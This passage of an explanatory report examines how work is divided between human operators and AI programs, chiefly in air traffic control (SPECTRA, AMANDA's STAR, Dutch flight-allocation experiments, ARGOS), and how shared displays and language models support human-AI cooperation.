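In the ten-case example, giving the operator two cases was best because accuracy fell by five points per case. If it actually fell by ten, that division would produce 8.0 correct answers, no better than the AI alone. If it fell by fifteen, the result would be 7.8, worse than the AI alone. For the radar method, Kaza and colleagues' simulations suggested that it tolerates errors of about 0.1 in the operator's measured rates.

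Workload is difficult to measure while someone is working. People usually complete the TLX questionnaire after a task, which is too late for a program that has to allocate the next one. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) investigates whether simulated agents can forecast the ratings, comparing their forecasts with ratings from 162 people. Such a forecast could help a designer choose between displays. A program that allocates tasks also needs data on whether a particular operator is tired at the time, which an average for many users does not provide.

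**Miscalibrated confidence** can keep cases from an operator who should handle them. An AI is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the cases in which its confidence is 70%. Suppose it is 90% confident about a group of unusual alarms but right on only 60% of them, while the operator is right on 80%. A rule that assigns each alarm to whichever has the lower estimated chance of error would compare the AI's apparent 10% with the operator's 20% and leave all the alarms with the AI. Because the operator never sees them, the mistake can go unnoticed.

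The training formula has a calibration problem of its own. The program estimates the expert's accuracy by dividing the "defer" share by the sum of all the other shares. In the earlier example, this correctly gives 44/56, or about 80%. But the "defer" share can exceed one half, and a share of 55% would give an estimated accuracy of 122%. Mou and colleagues list miscalibration among the limitations that later versions of the method address.

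Even a well-calibrated estimate goes out of date when **the operator's skill changes**. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also found nine people in an image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the project's attention checks.

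Their remedy is to give the program a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this was consistently more accurate than standard learning to defer. The experts were simulated, though for the photographs their accuracy followed curves from real people. In use, the program would get evidence of the operator's performance only from the cases it passes on, so if it stops passing them on because the operator seems tired, it has no evidence of when the operator has recovered. The program also needs feedback on whether the operator was right, and in a power plant the true cause of an alarm may not be known until days later.

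Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead count how many cases the person has taken since the session began. In their simulation, the person's accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls with fatigue. Each referral therefore affects the person's accuracy on later ones, and the program can handle a moderately hard case itself so that the person is fresher for a harder one. The program also keeps the number of referrals between a lower and an upper limit, much as Millot and Kamoun did with workload. During training, a penalty for referring too much or too little grows until the program stays within these limits.

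On four collections of images, the method performed better than programs that assume people's accuracy stays constant. But all the people were simulated, and their accuracy followed the same type of fatigue curve that Zhang and colleagues had used to train the program. The simulation also assumes that people do not tire from cases the AI handles. That assumption would be wrong for operators who keep checking the AI's work, as the controllers in SPECTRA V2 did.

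**Frequent switching** can be a problem even when every estimate is right. Kaza and colleagues note that varying the load from batch to batch can itself cause stress and fatigue, which their optimal method does not take into account. For work where this matters, they suggest a constant load, which performed almost as well as the optimal method in their simulations.

Keeping the operator's workload constant is harder once tasks are under way. Suppose a program hands a task to the AI whenever the operator's workload rises above 80% of capacity and returns it whenever the workload falls below 80%. If the workload hovered around 80%, the task would pass back and forth, and each time it returned, the operator would have to work out what the AI had done. Designers can reduce this switching by using two limits, so that the AI takes the task at 80% and returns it only below 60%. The irreversible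 assignments in SPECTRA V1's implicit mode prevented switching altogether but frustrated the certified controllers.

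## Can the work be split into tasks that do not interfere?

The work can be only partly split into tasks that do not interfere. However designers divide an air traffic sector, some aircraft or conflicts will concern both the operator and the AI. The allocation programs described so far took a given list of alarms, radar objects or conflicts and shared it out as if the items were independent. That is reasonable for radar objects, because classifying one as hostile does not change the next, but not for aircraft, because turning one moves it towards some of the others and away from the rest.

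### Three aircraft, one problem

In *Respective Demands of Task and Function Allocation on Human-Machine Co-operation Design* (2002), Jean-Michel Hoc and the engineer Serge Debernard used an example with three aircraft to describe this difficulty. Suppose aircraft A, B and C are all at the same level. A is flying east and is on course to come too close to B, which is flying north. A few minutes later, A will come too close to C, which is also flying north on a track further east.

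The controller sees one problem and solves it in two steps. The controller first turns A to the right so that it passes behind B, and holds that heading until A has also passed behind C. The controller then sends A back to its course.

A program that works with pairs of aircraft lists two conflicts, A with B and A with C. If the controller hands the first to the program, it turns A behind B and returns A to its original course as soon as the two are clear. This correctly solves the conflict between A and B, but A is now heading for C again, with less time left to resolve that conflict. If the assignment is also irreversible, as it was in SPECTRA V1's implicit mode, the controller cannot give orders to A in the meantime and can only move C.

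The program can even create a conflict. Suppose A would have passed 7 nautical miles from C, crossing in front of it at a right angle and at the same speed. To avoid B, the program turns A by 20 degrees for 30 miles and then brings it back over another 30. The detour adds about 3.6 miles, so A reaches C's track late and passes about 4.5 miles from C, which is less than the 5-mile minimum.

SAINTEX did not handle conflicts that had a third aircraft nearby. This check can miss aircraft C, which may be far away when A and B meet. Hoc and Debernard reported that controllers refused to hand over two-aircraft conflicts that belonged to larger problems. This made sense, because a controller who gave up the first conflict would have had to predict what the program would do with A and plan around it.

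*Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza et al., 2022) cites earlier research that gives a different account, in which controllers tended to solve conflicts pair by pair, even when several aircraft were involved. The two accounts are compatible, because a controller can deal with B first and C second and still choose a turn for B that also works for C. Problems arise when a different agent chooses the turn for B without knowing about the choice for C.

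### Roles, tasks and functions

Designers can avoid some of this trouble by handing over a larger or smaller piece of the work.

| What the machine receives | Example | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| A role | The planning controller's whole job | The ability to do everything the job includes, and to coordinate with the people around it |
| A task | One conflict, from detection to the return to course | The ability to finish the task alone, and a definition of the task that matches the operator's |
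| A function | Calculating the turn that takes A behind B and C | Skill at one step, and a way to receive the operator's definition of the problem |

Delegating a role to the machine creates the fewest boundaries within the work but requires the most capable machine. Delegating a function requires much less skill from the machine and keeps the operator's view of the problem whole, because the operator decides that A, B and C belong together before asking for help. However, the operator has to stay involved in every problem. The Valenciennes group moved to function delegation next, in the AMANDA platform, which had two human controllers.

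The Dutch researchers De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, they argue that dividing work by function pushes people into supervising a machine. In the arrangement they criticize, a program performs the same function for every flight, such as proposing solutions, and the controller approves each one. Checking a proposal can take as long as finding a solution, so the controller may save no time.

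Much of this disagreement is about who acts first. A controller who checks a program's proposal has to reconstruct the problem the program was solving. There is less to reconstruct when the controller sets the problem and the program fills in a step. In his doctoral thesis, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) moves towards this second arrangement for difficult flights, suggesting that a program might offer alternatives after controllers have found their own solution.

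### By conflict or by flight

The SPECTRA engineers divided traffic by conflict, but the Dutch group divides it by flight, so at any moment either the controller or the program has full control of a given aircraft, including its route, level and separation from others.

Dividing the work by conflict may give the program aircraft A's conflict with B and the controller A's conflict with C, so both have reason to give orders to A. Dividing it by flight puts either the controller or the program in charge of A, so A cannot receive contradictory orders. But if the controller has A and the program has B, neither has full control of the conflict between the two aircraft. The Dutch group calls this a mixed conflict.

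Dividing the work by flight also requires more of the program. SAINTEX could decline any conflict it could not solve, but a program that controls a flight must handle whatever happens to that flight.

### Six controllers and 104 flights

De Rooij, Tisza and Borst tested the idea with six professional controllers from the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Each controller worked alone with one program for 90 minutes, after a five-minute simulated handover. Every session used the same 104 flights, with 15 to 30 in the airspace at a time.

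The display coloured each arriving flight green, to suggest that the controller keep it, or blue, to suggest delegating it. Each controller received suggestions based on a different rule:

- **By change of level.** One controller was advised to keep the flights that needed little or no change of level and delegate the rest, and another to do the reverse.
- **By sector.** Two controllers were advised to keep one half of the airspace and delegate the other, in opposite ways.
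- **All or nothing.** One controller was advised to keep every flight, and one to delegate every flight.

Controllers could ignore the suggestions, and they could delegate a flight or take it back at any time. The program followed simple rules. It kept its own flights apart by changing their levels, but it could not turn them or give them shortcuts, and it did not display its plans. The controller had to resolve every conflict between one of the program's flights and one of their own.

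Most of the controllers largely ignored the suggestions. They still delegated a great deal, controlling flights themselves for only 23% of total flight time, but they issued 51% of all orders to aircraft. An aircraft under human control therefore received about three and a half times as many orders per minute as one under the program's control.

Of the flights that changed hands, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller, who had often taken them just to give a shortcut that the program could not. The experimenters had divided the work by flight, but the controllers partly went back to dividing it by function because the program lacked some of the functions. This may be why the share of delegated flights had no significant correlation with the workload that controllers reported.

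Three of the six controllers rejected allocation by sector outright. The one who tried to follow it found a lone manual flight among automated ones hard to handle. All six agreed that a person should keep flights with complicated climbs or descents, and most wanted to delegate flights that crossed at a steady level.

The experiment shows that experienced controllers will share an airspace with a program, but it does not show how the rules compare, because each controller tried only one. It was also an easy test, with no wind, no radio calls and pilots who obeyed instantly.

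### Why mixed conflicts are hard

One mixed conflict in the experiment came close enough to trigger the short-term conflict alert, which surprised the controller. He explained that the automated flight had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". All six controllers said they paid less attention to blue flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them.

Reduced attention is part of the benefit of delegation, because a controller who watched every blue flight closely would save little effort. It becomes a danger only when a blue flight affects a green one. The controller then has to look up the blue flight's level, direction and recent orders before acting, and may have only the two minutes' warning given by the short-term alert.

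De Rooij and colleagues set out three ways to resolve mixed conflicts:

- **The controller resolves them**, or delegates the second aircraft too, so that the program has both. This protects the controller's plan but depends on the controller noticing the conflict.
- **The program proposes a solution**, which it carries out either when the controller accepts it or unless the controller objects. Controllers tend to be reluctant to accept such proposals.
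- **The program steers its own aircraft around the controller's.** This takes work off the controller, but moving only one of the two aircraft can produce a poor solution.

If both agents are free to act, they can also undo each other's work. Suppose aircraft A and B are converging at 35,000 feet. If the controller sends A down 1,000 feet at the same moment the program sends B down 1,000 feet, the two aircraft will still be in conflict, now at 34,000 feet. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst point to a remedy from research on assigning flights to different human controllers. A program works out which aircraft can resolve the conflict with the smaller deviation, and whoever controls that aircraft acts.

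### Keeping interacting flights together

It would be better to have fewer mixed conflicts in the first place. Among 20 flights there are 190 possible pairs. If the controller and the program take ten flights each, 100 of those pairs are mixed, so about 53% of conflicts would be mixed if the flights were divided at random. If the program takes only two flights, the figure is 19%. An even split therefore produces the most mixed conflicts, unless the allocator deliberately keeps together flights that will interact.

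De Rooij tested this in the main experiment of his thesis. Fourteen controllers from Maastricht's Brussels sectors worked through the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, with about half the flights automated each time. They could not change the allocation. The two versions divided the traffic as follows:

- **By flow**, the program received flights that changed level by less than 5,000 feet, along with the streams into and out of Amsterdam.
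- **By interaction**, the researchers simulated the traffic in advance, looked for pairs predicted to come within 10 nautical miles of each other, and gave both flights to the same agent.

Half the controllers started with each version. De Rooij based most of his analysis on the first 20 minutes, because the controllers' share of the traffic rose to 63% at the end of the flow version.

Controllers used a tool to check how close two aircraft would come, and they checked about 18 pairs per run in both versions. Most of these pairs were mixed under allocation by flow, while the checks under allocation by interaction were split more evenly between mixed pairs and pairs of the controllers' own flights. Eight short-term conflict alerts sounded during the experiment, all under allocation by flow and each with a different controller. Five controllers strongly disliked allocation by flow, and none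 strongly disliked allocation by interaction. Nine of the fourteen preferred allocation by interaction, two preferred allocation by flow, and three had no preference.

The alerts are weaker evidence than they look, because most came from a single situation in which the program brought Amsterdam arrivals down later than a controller would have. The program did not include neighbouring control centres' written agreements about where aircraft should reach certain levels. Adding them might have prevented most of the alerts under either allocation. Efficiency hardly differed. Under allocation by interaction, traffic flew an average of 4 miles less for nine controllers and 3 miles more for five, out of about 13,400 miles.

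Allocation by interaction also needs a forecast. De Rooij's forecast came from a simulation of the same windless traffic that the controllers then handled, and a real allocator would have less information. An earlier study in the thesis is more encouraging. Fifteen controllers looked at radar snapshots and marked which other aircraft made a particular flight complex. They largely agreed, and a program trained on their answers found 89% of the aircraft that all of them had marked. The program predicted their ratings of the flight's overall complexity much less well, and its predictions explained only 16% of the variation.

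A more basic limit is that interactions form chains. If aircraft A interacts with B, B with C, and C with D, one agent must handle all four to keep every interacting pair together. In dense traffic, these chains could link most aircraft in the sector, and the allocator would have to either split a chain between agents or give one agent nearly all the traffic.

In *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator*, Verkade (2026) built an allocator that estimates how many interactions each flight will have, how many of those would be mixed, and whether each agent has enough flights. It consistently gave the more complex flights to the human. But the two professional controllers who tried it moved many flights by hand and had little trust in either the allocator or the program controlling the flights. Two controllers are too few for a firm conclusion, but they behaved much like the six in the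 first experiment.

### ARGOS

The Maastricht centre is developing a system along these lines, called ARGOS (ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System). The centre belongs to EUROCONTROL, a European intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* describes two routes to full automation. One automates more and more functions for all traffic, and passes through a stage in which people mainly monitor the machine. The other, which Maastricht chose, automates a limited part of the traffic completely and then expands that part.

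ARGOS would keep aircraft apart by itself in basic situations, such as high-altitude flights that need little attention, and support controllers' decisions in complex ones. In Millot's terms, cooperation would be horizontal in the basic situations and vertical in the complex ones. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives night traffic as an example of when the system might carry out its own solutions. SAINTEX's designers started with the same kind of traffic.

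ARGOS still appears to be in development. EUROCONTROL (2026) advertised for a programmer to work on the project's interface. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) records a contract for work on the prototype, signed on 23 July 2026 and worth about €510,000 over up to three years.

### Testing a proposed split

The simplest way for designers to check a division of work before anyone relies on it is to replay recorded traffic, apply the proposed rule and count the interactions that cross the boundary between operator and AI. In the three-aircraft example, giving the program only A puts both conflicts across the boundary, giving it only B puts one there, and giving it all three puts none. The replay should include difficult days, because a storm that sends every flight through the same gap, for example, can link aircraft that were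 unrelated when the program assigned them.

A low count is not enough if operators group the work differently. Designers can show operators the same traffic, ask which aircraft they would handle as one problem, and check how often the proposed split separates aircraft in the same group. Once the system is in use, operators may refuse to hand over tasks that the AI could do, as the French controllers did, which suggests that the work has been divided into the wrong tasks. If they take flights back for less than a minute, as the Dutch group observed, that suggests the AI lacks a function the work requires.

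For the interactions that remain, both agents need to know in advance who will yield, but a clear rule can still be a bad one. In de Rooij's second experiment, the controller always had to resolve a mixed conflict and could give orders only to the green aircraft, even when the easiest solution was for the blue one to start its planned descent early. Controllers disliked this and wanted a way to prompt the program. A rule based on the smaller deviation would have avoided many of these cases, but such a rule works only if both agents calculate the deviation the same way and the controller learns the result in time to act on it.

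## What must the operator and the AI both see when both can act?

An operator and an AI that can both act on a process must each know what the other is trying to do. In *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, Millot and Lemoine evaluated the vertical and horizontal structures and concluded that choosing one of them does not by itself produce real cooperation. Each agent also needs know-how-to-cooperate, the ability to handle interference and make its partner's work easier, which depends on knowing the partner's intentions. For example, a controller who doesn't know that the program is about to turn an aircraft cannot keep out of the program's way or help it.

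### The common frame of reference

People who work together build a common frame of reference, a shared understanding of the situation. Each person also has a private understanding, which can differ from the shared one. Debernard and colleagues divide the contents of the common frame into five kinds, which follow the steps of solving a problem. The examples below use the three aircraft discussed earlier, where A is flying east and has to pass behind B and then C.

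| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Information | A is flying east at the same level as B |
| Problems | A and B will come too close, and C belongs to the same problem |
| Strategies | Turn A behind B |
| Solutions | Turn A 20 degrees to the right at 22:35 |
| Commands | The order that goes to A's pilot |

A difference between the controller and the program near the top of the table affects everything below it. For example, the controller may treat three aircraft as one problem while the program includes only A and B.

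The screens in the SPECTRA experiments showed only part of this. SAINTEX and the controllers could mark conflicts on them, but Debernard and colleagues point out that the screens left out other results of the controllers' thinking, and that SAINTEX followed its own strategy. A controller who wanted to deal with a third aircraft at the same time had no way to tell SAINTEX.

Guiost and colleagues note that people save time by guessing what a coworker has in mind, and that some of these guesses are partly wrong. The Valenciennes group therefore wanted a more formal way for a person and a program to build a common frame of reference.

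### The common work space

Their solution was the common work space, a display on which the shared understanding is written down and which both agents can change. It gives each agent some extra work:

- **Updating.** Each agent adds what it has worked out, such as a new problem or a proposed turn.
- **Checking.** Each agent compares the display with its own understanding and looks for differences.
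- **Settling differences.** The agents find out where they differ and then remove the difference.

Debernard and colleagues distinguish three ways to settle a difference. In negotiation, the agents explain themselves until one of them changes their mind or they change the display. In acceptance, an agent adopts the partner's version because negotiating would take too long or to make the partner's work easier. In imposition, the partner has to adopt the agent's version.

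A program can easily accept or impose a solution, but in 2009 Debernard and colleagues considered it very difficult to build a program that could really negotiate with people. Two air traffic controllers can persuade each other with a few words because each knows what the other means by a remark such as "that's too tight". A program of that time needed the explanation spelled out in operational data, such as the distance between two particular aircraft.

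### AMANDA V1: how human controllers do it

Before building a program, the group studied how people keep a common frame of reference. AMANDA V1 had no AI. Professional controllers from the Bordeaux control centre took part in two experiments on a traffic simulator.

In the first, seven pairs of controllers managed a sector, and the researchers periodically stopped the simulation to ask the tactical controllers what they planned to do. The researchers concluded that a program should work within the controller's own version of a problem and add to it. They also decided to display each problem on a full radar image, with the aircraft involved in colour and the rest in grey, so that controllers could concentrate on one problem without losing sight of the other traffic.

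In the second experiment, each of six teams managed a single sector with one planning controller and two tactical controllers. The researchers divided the aircraft between the tactical controllers in advance. Neither could give orders to the other's aircraft, so they had to cooperate whenever a conflict involved one aircraft from each controller's group.

The researchers coded what the two tactical controllers said to each other. When one controller said "Look at AFR and IEA", naming two flights, the researchers coded it as volunteering a problem. Ten seconds later, the other controller said "Turn AFR behind IEA", which the researchers coded as volunteering a strategy.

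The controllers volunteered information in 58% of the coded exchanges and requested it in 15%. The rest dealt with detecting or settling differences. The controllers settled 58% of their differences by imposition, 23% by negotiation and 19% by acceptance. Negotiation concerned strategy in 75% of cases.

Debernard and colleagues explain that imposition and acceptance take less effort than negotiation when traffic is heavy. The fixed division of aircraft may also have encouraged imposition, since each controller had the sole right to give orders to half the traffic. It makes sense that strategy was the exception, because while a flight's level is a matter of fact, there may be several good ways to separate two aircraft, and the choice affects what both controllers have to do next.

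Timing also seemed to matter. The researchers divided the period around each conflict into five-minute zones, measured from when the conflict alert would have sounded if nobody had acted. One team volunteered a lot of information in the early zones and had few differences to settle later. Another said little in the first two zones, began to deal with its problems in the third, and was still settling differences when the aircraft were already close. Two teams cannot show that early talk prevents trouble, because a well-organised team might both talk early and disagree less.

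Hoc and Carlier (2002), in *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation*, analysed the talk of two radar controllers who shared a busy sector, and found that their common frame of reference helped them detect and resolve interference implicitly, so speech shows only part of the cooperation. For a designer, the most useful figure from AMANDA V1 is probably the almost four-to-one ratio of volunteered to requested information, because a program that provides information only when asked would leave out the most common kind of exchange.

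### AMANDA V2: "turn A behind B"

AMANDA V2 added an AI called STAR (a French acronym for "resolution assistance system") and a common work space. Two human controllers worked with it, a planning controller and a tactical controller. Under the division of work that the researchers came to prefer, they would handle aircraft A, B and C like this:

1. The planning controller notices that A and B will come too close and groups them on the display. (The French papers call such a group a cluster.) STAR does not look for conflicts itself.
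2. The planning controller enters a strategy, "turn A behind B", without saying when or by how much.
3. STAR calculates a set of possible paths that fit the strategy. It chooses one by weighing the controllers' preferences, the distance between aircraft, the number of orders and turns, and the size of the largest turn.
4. STAR finds that the new path brings A too close to C. It displays the path anyway and adds C to the group as a warning.
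5. The tactical controller revises the plan. He or she can add "turn A behind C", mark an area that A must avoid, or tell STAR to ignore C and deal with that aircraft personally.
6. STAR calculates a new path. The tactical controller can carry it out or delegate it to STAR, which waits for the right moment, checks again that the turn will not cause a conflict, and sends the order to the aircraft.

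This is function delegation. The controllers define the problem and the strategy, and STAR does only the calculation and, if they wish, the execution. Guiost and colleagues explain that the designers reserved strategy for the humans to avoid disagreements. In AMANDA V1, controllers also negotiated most often about strategy, but STAR could negotiate only in the sense that it recalculated when they changed its instructions.

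Cooperation in the example is vertical until the sixth step, because STAR calculates and warns but cannot affect any aircraft. Cooperation becomes horizontal when the tactical controller delegates the turn, because both can then send orders. The controller delegates one manoeuvre at a time and has already seen it. With SAINTEX, the controller handed over the whole conflict, including the choice of strategy.

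STAR's warning about C also resembles the output of the critiquing programs described earlier, which are little help when the plan exists only in the user's head. AMANDA V2 avoided this problem by having controllers enter their strategy, but that took time, and they found the interface awkward. Debernard and colleagues concluded that entering a strategy had to take fewer steps.

### What happened when controllers used it

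Three pairs of professional controllers each tested AMANDA V2 for two days. After practising, they worked through three situations, in a different order for each pair. The scenarios lasted 45 minutes and contained 36 to 42 aircraft, about twice the usual traffic.

| Situation | Who groups the aircraft | Who sets the strategy in the system | Who can delegate to STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Planning controller | Nobody, since STAR is off | Nobody |
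| B | Planning controller | Planning controller, though the tactical controller can change it | Tactical controller |
| C | Planning controller | Tactical controller | Tactical controller |

The controllers created a group on the display for 93% of conflicts. In the two situations with STAR, they added a strategy or a timed order to 75% of the groups. They delegated 63% of those to STAR at least in part, but only 24% of the delegated groups completely. Out of 100 groups, they therefore delegated about 47 at least in part and about 11 completely.

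Delegation was usually incomplete because tactical controllers often sent the second order, which returns the aircraft to its route, themselves. STAR waited to send it until the aircraft would be at least 12 nautical miles apart, and controllers often acted before then. Debernard and colleagues infer from this that controllers were still monitoring the conflicts. It also means that STAR saved them less work than the number of delegated conflicts suggests.

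Controllers entered a strategy or timed order more often in situation B than in situation C (85% against 65%), but they delegated more solutions to STAR in C (56% against 41%). The delegation figures fit the overall 63% only if they are percentages of all groups, including those without a strategy. If so, tactical controllers delegated about 86% of the plans in C, where they set the strategy, but only about 48% in B, where the planning controller usually set it. Controllers may be more willing to delegate plans they made themselves. However, STAR carried out more of each delegated plan in B.

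Workload ratings differed significantly only between situations A and C, and were higher in C. Debernard and colleagues therefore recommend B, in which the planning controller prepares a strategy and the tactical controller judges the result. Records of the controllers' actions support this recommendation. In B, the tactical controller gave fewer orders to aircraft and spent the time on the common work space instead. In C, the tactical controller was busier than without STAR. A single operator would have to do both jobs, which is closer to C than to B.

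Aircraft used less fuel without STAR (situation A) in 66% of cases, but the difference was only 1 to 2%. Debernard and colleagues attribute it to STAR's margin of 12 miles, twice the required 6, which made aircraft fly further.

*Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers Decisions* (Annebicque, Crévits and colleagues, 2008) gives an almost opposite description of the same program. It reports that STAR passed other aircraft as closely as the standard allowed and returned to the route as soon as it could, while controllers preferred a margin of about 15 miles and turns of less than 30 degrees. The controllers found STAR's efficiency disconcerting. The two accounts agree that STAR's margins differed from the controllers' but disagree about which were larger, so the explanation for the fuel result is uncertain.

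The warnings caused a different problem, because they filled the shared display with a category of aircraft that the controllers did not seem to use. STAR automatically added every aircraft that might interfere with a solution, often one that was climbing or descending. Annebicque and colleagues report that controllers seemed to think of an aircraft as either part of the conflict or not.

### What three pairs can show

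Three pairs are enough to reveal faults in a design, such as an awkward interface or a margin that controllers keep overriding, but too few to measure its benefits. If each of the six controllers gave one workload rating per situation, a standard two-sided Wilcoxon test could give a significant result only if all six ratings changed in the same direction. The lack of a significant difference between A and B therefore does not show that STAR added no work in B.

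Guiost and colleagues report that the conflict alert never sounded, even with doubled traffic. But controllers had the common work space in all three situations compared, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done as well with radar and paper strips alone.

Annebicque and colleagues also caution that the simulation left out the neighbouring sectors, so planning controllers could change the levels at which aircraft entered or left without negotiating with anyone. They did this to remove conflicts in advance, which artificially reduced the tactical controllers' workload.

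The two controllers completed their tasks while hardly speaking to each other, which is the clearest sign that the common work space was useful. Annebicque and colleagues infer that the display gave the controllers all the information they needed. *AMANDA V3* adds that professional controllers liked it very much, and describes plans to extend it to neighbouring sectors. Debernard, Riera and Poulain (2014), in *The Common Work Space for the Support of Supervision and Human-Machine Cooperation*, also applied the idea to nuclear fuel reprocessing, which is already highly automated. They wanted the operator and the machine to compare their views so that the operator would keep actively looking for faults.

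### Displaying the limits instead of an answer

Controllers can dislike a program's manoeuvres even when they are good. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) observes that optimised paths often look erratic or robotic to controllers, which reduces trust and makes the manoeuvres harder to express in standard radio phrases. The controllers who worked with STAR reacted similarly.

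One alternative is to display which manoeuvres are safe and let the controller choose. Suppose A can avoid both B and C by turning right between 15 and 40 degrees. STAR would display one turn in that range, while this display would mark the whole range as safe and everything else as unsafe. A controller who prefers a wider margin can see whether there is room for it.

According to *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026), the Maastricht control centre brought such a display, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display, into daily use in 2024. The paper reports that controllers find this kind of tool effective and easy to interpret, but that it does not necessarily make traffic more efficient and often fails to produce the best solution. Existing versions also handle only fairly simple problems, such as a detour with one turning point.

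Zou and colleagues therefore built a program that uses the same map of safe and unsafe areas to find routes with several turning points. In a Dutch sector, its fastest version averaged 3.2 milliseconds per route, quick enough for a controller to try one idea after another. They have not yet tested whether controllers understand its routes better than those of other programs.

### Can an operator negotiate with a language model?

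Controllers who disagreed with STAR could say so only through the options in its interface. A language model can take a reason in ordinary words, such as "there's a storm south of B", and reply in ordinary words. The operator no longer has to translate every reason into operational data, which was the obstacle Debernard and colleagues described in 2009, but the operator and the model may still interpret the same words differently.

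People in conversation constantly check that they understand each other by asking questions and confirming what they have heard. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did so less often than humans and seemed to respond as if they were already understood. If a controller says "take him behind the other one", a model may answer just as fluently when it is guessing which aircraft the controller means as when it has identified them.

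People also make less effort with machines. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. In the paper's own study, people solved a puzzle with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, while the researchers varied how much the partners knew about the situation. The pairs behaved like human teams in some ways but clearly differently in others.

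Earlier research on human pairs, which Poelitz and colleagues review, suggests that a shared display should show the work itself, which often helps more than a view of the partner's face. In one study, people discussed the layout of a bank, with or without a shared space for writing their report. The shared space helped them remember the arguments for their solution but made no significant difference to how well they remembered the solution. The researchers suggest that people take care to agree on a solution with or without the shared space, but let unclear arguments pass. AMANDA V2 displayed problems, strategies and solutions, but had no place for the reasons behind them, which a language model could help to record.

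Tests of language models as controllers have been less encouraging. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models with a human controller over exchanges of several turns. The best setup scored only 0.31 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely two texts match. ROUGE-L is a poor test of safety, because a correct order in different words scores badly. It is more telling that all the models improved when the researchers replaced the models' own earlier replies with the true record of the conversation. The models' mistakes had been building up because each reply relied on a faulty record. The researchers recommend keeping current models out of the control loop and using them for work such as drafting routine messages.

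However, a language model does not have to calculate the manoeuvre. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), a small language model chose whether drones should speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Training on labelled examples raised its accuracy from 27% to 88%, but in simulated traffic only 52% to 77% of its drones finished without a near collision. A larger model would probably do better, but it still seems sensible to let a language model turn the controller's words into a strategy such as "turn A behind B", display it for confirmation, and leave the path calculation to a specialised program like the one Zou and colleagues built.

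### Shared plans in practice

Several systems already let people and language models edit a plan together. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user and the AI share a plan, a list of steps in plain language, and the AI starts only when the user accepts it. The designers hoped that showing the plan early would reveal misunderstandings before they caused damage. Because both work from the same list, the system does not have to translate the user's edits into a separate internal plan.

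People can make an AI's plan worse by editing it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a payment, with a language model that first planned and then acted. Some participants could edit the plan, some could intervene while the model carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5.

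Three of the original plans were perfect, and editing reduced their average ratings to between 4.3 and 4.8. Another plan had a rating of 2 because it combined two actions in one step, and the model skipped one of them. Editing raised its rating to about 2.4 and its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Many participants also trusted flawed plans that looked plausible. As AI plans improve, a larger share of them will be good plans that editing could make worse.

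In one of the six tasks, the plan was correct but the model usually chose the wrong itinerary. Editing the plan could not fix this, and people who could only edit the plan succeeded 3% of the time. Intervening during execution raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Of the five contents, the plan displayed the strategy, but the mistake was in the solution. STAR displayed both the strategy and the solution before anyone delegated a manoeuvre.

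*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a common work space. Its system displayed the plan as a diagram that users could change directly or by writing to the model. The 13 users mixed the two methods, typically making broad changes in writing and then correcting details by hand. Of 178 written messages, 169 told the model what to do, and only nine described what was wrong. Users could have discussed the plan with the model, but they mostly imposed their own version, as the controllers in AMANDA V1 often did. They also checked results less carefully as the session went on.

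The same study also tested what the model needs to see. On arithmetic problems, plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the model revised the whole plan, 66% when it saw the whole plan but revised only the part that needed changing, and 55% when it saw and revised only that part. But when it revised the whole plan, the model sometimes changed steps that the user wanted to keep. A controller who asked for a new turn for aircraft A would not want the plan for aircraft D to change too.

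A shared display may also help little if nobody has agreed who checks what. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions in which an AI analysed archaeological data, either alone or with one or two partners in a shared work space. The partners were simulated by the same language model, so the results may not hold for real people.

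| Team | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.71 |
| AI with a data specialist | 0.69 |
| AI with a researcher | 0.68 |
| AI with both | 0.63 |

The largest team exchanged the most messages and did worst. Kotalwar and colleagues then had the teams begin by recording who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. The teams also decided which actions required a particular member's approval. This raised the three-member team's score by 0.13, to about 0.76. The smaller teams gained only 0.03 and 0.05, which could be chance. The AI alone scored 0.71, and even the best team score was not far enough above that to show that the team was better.

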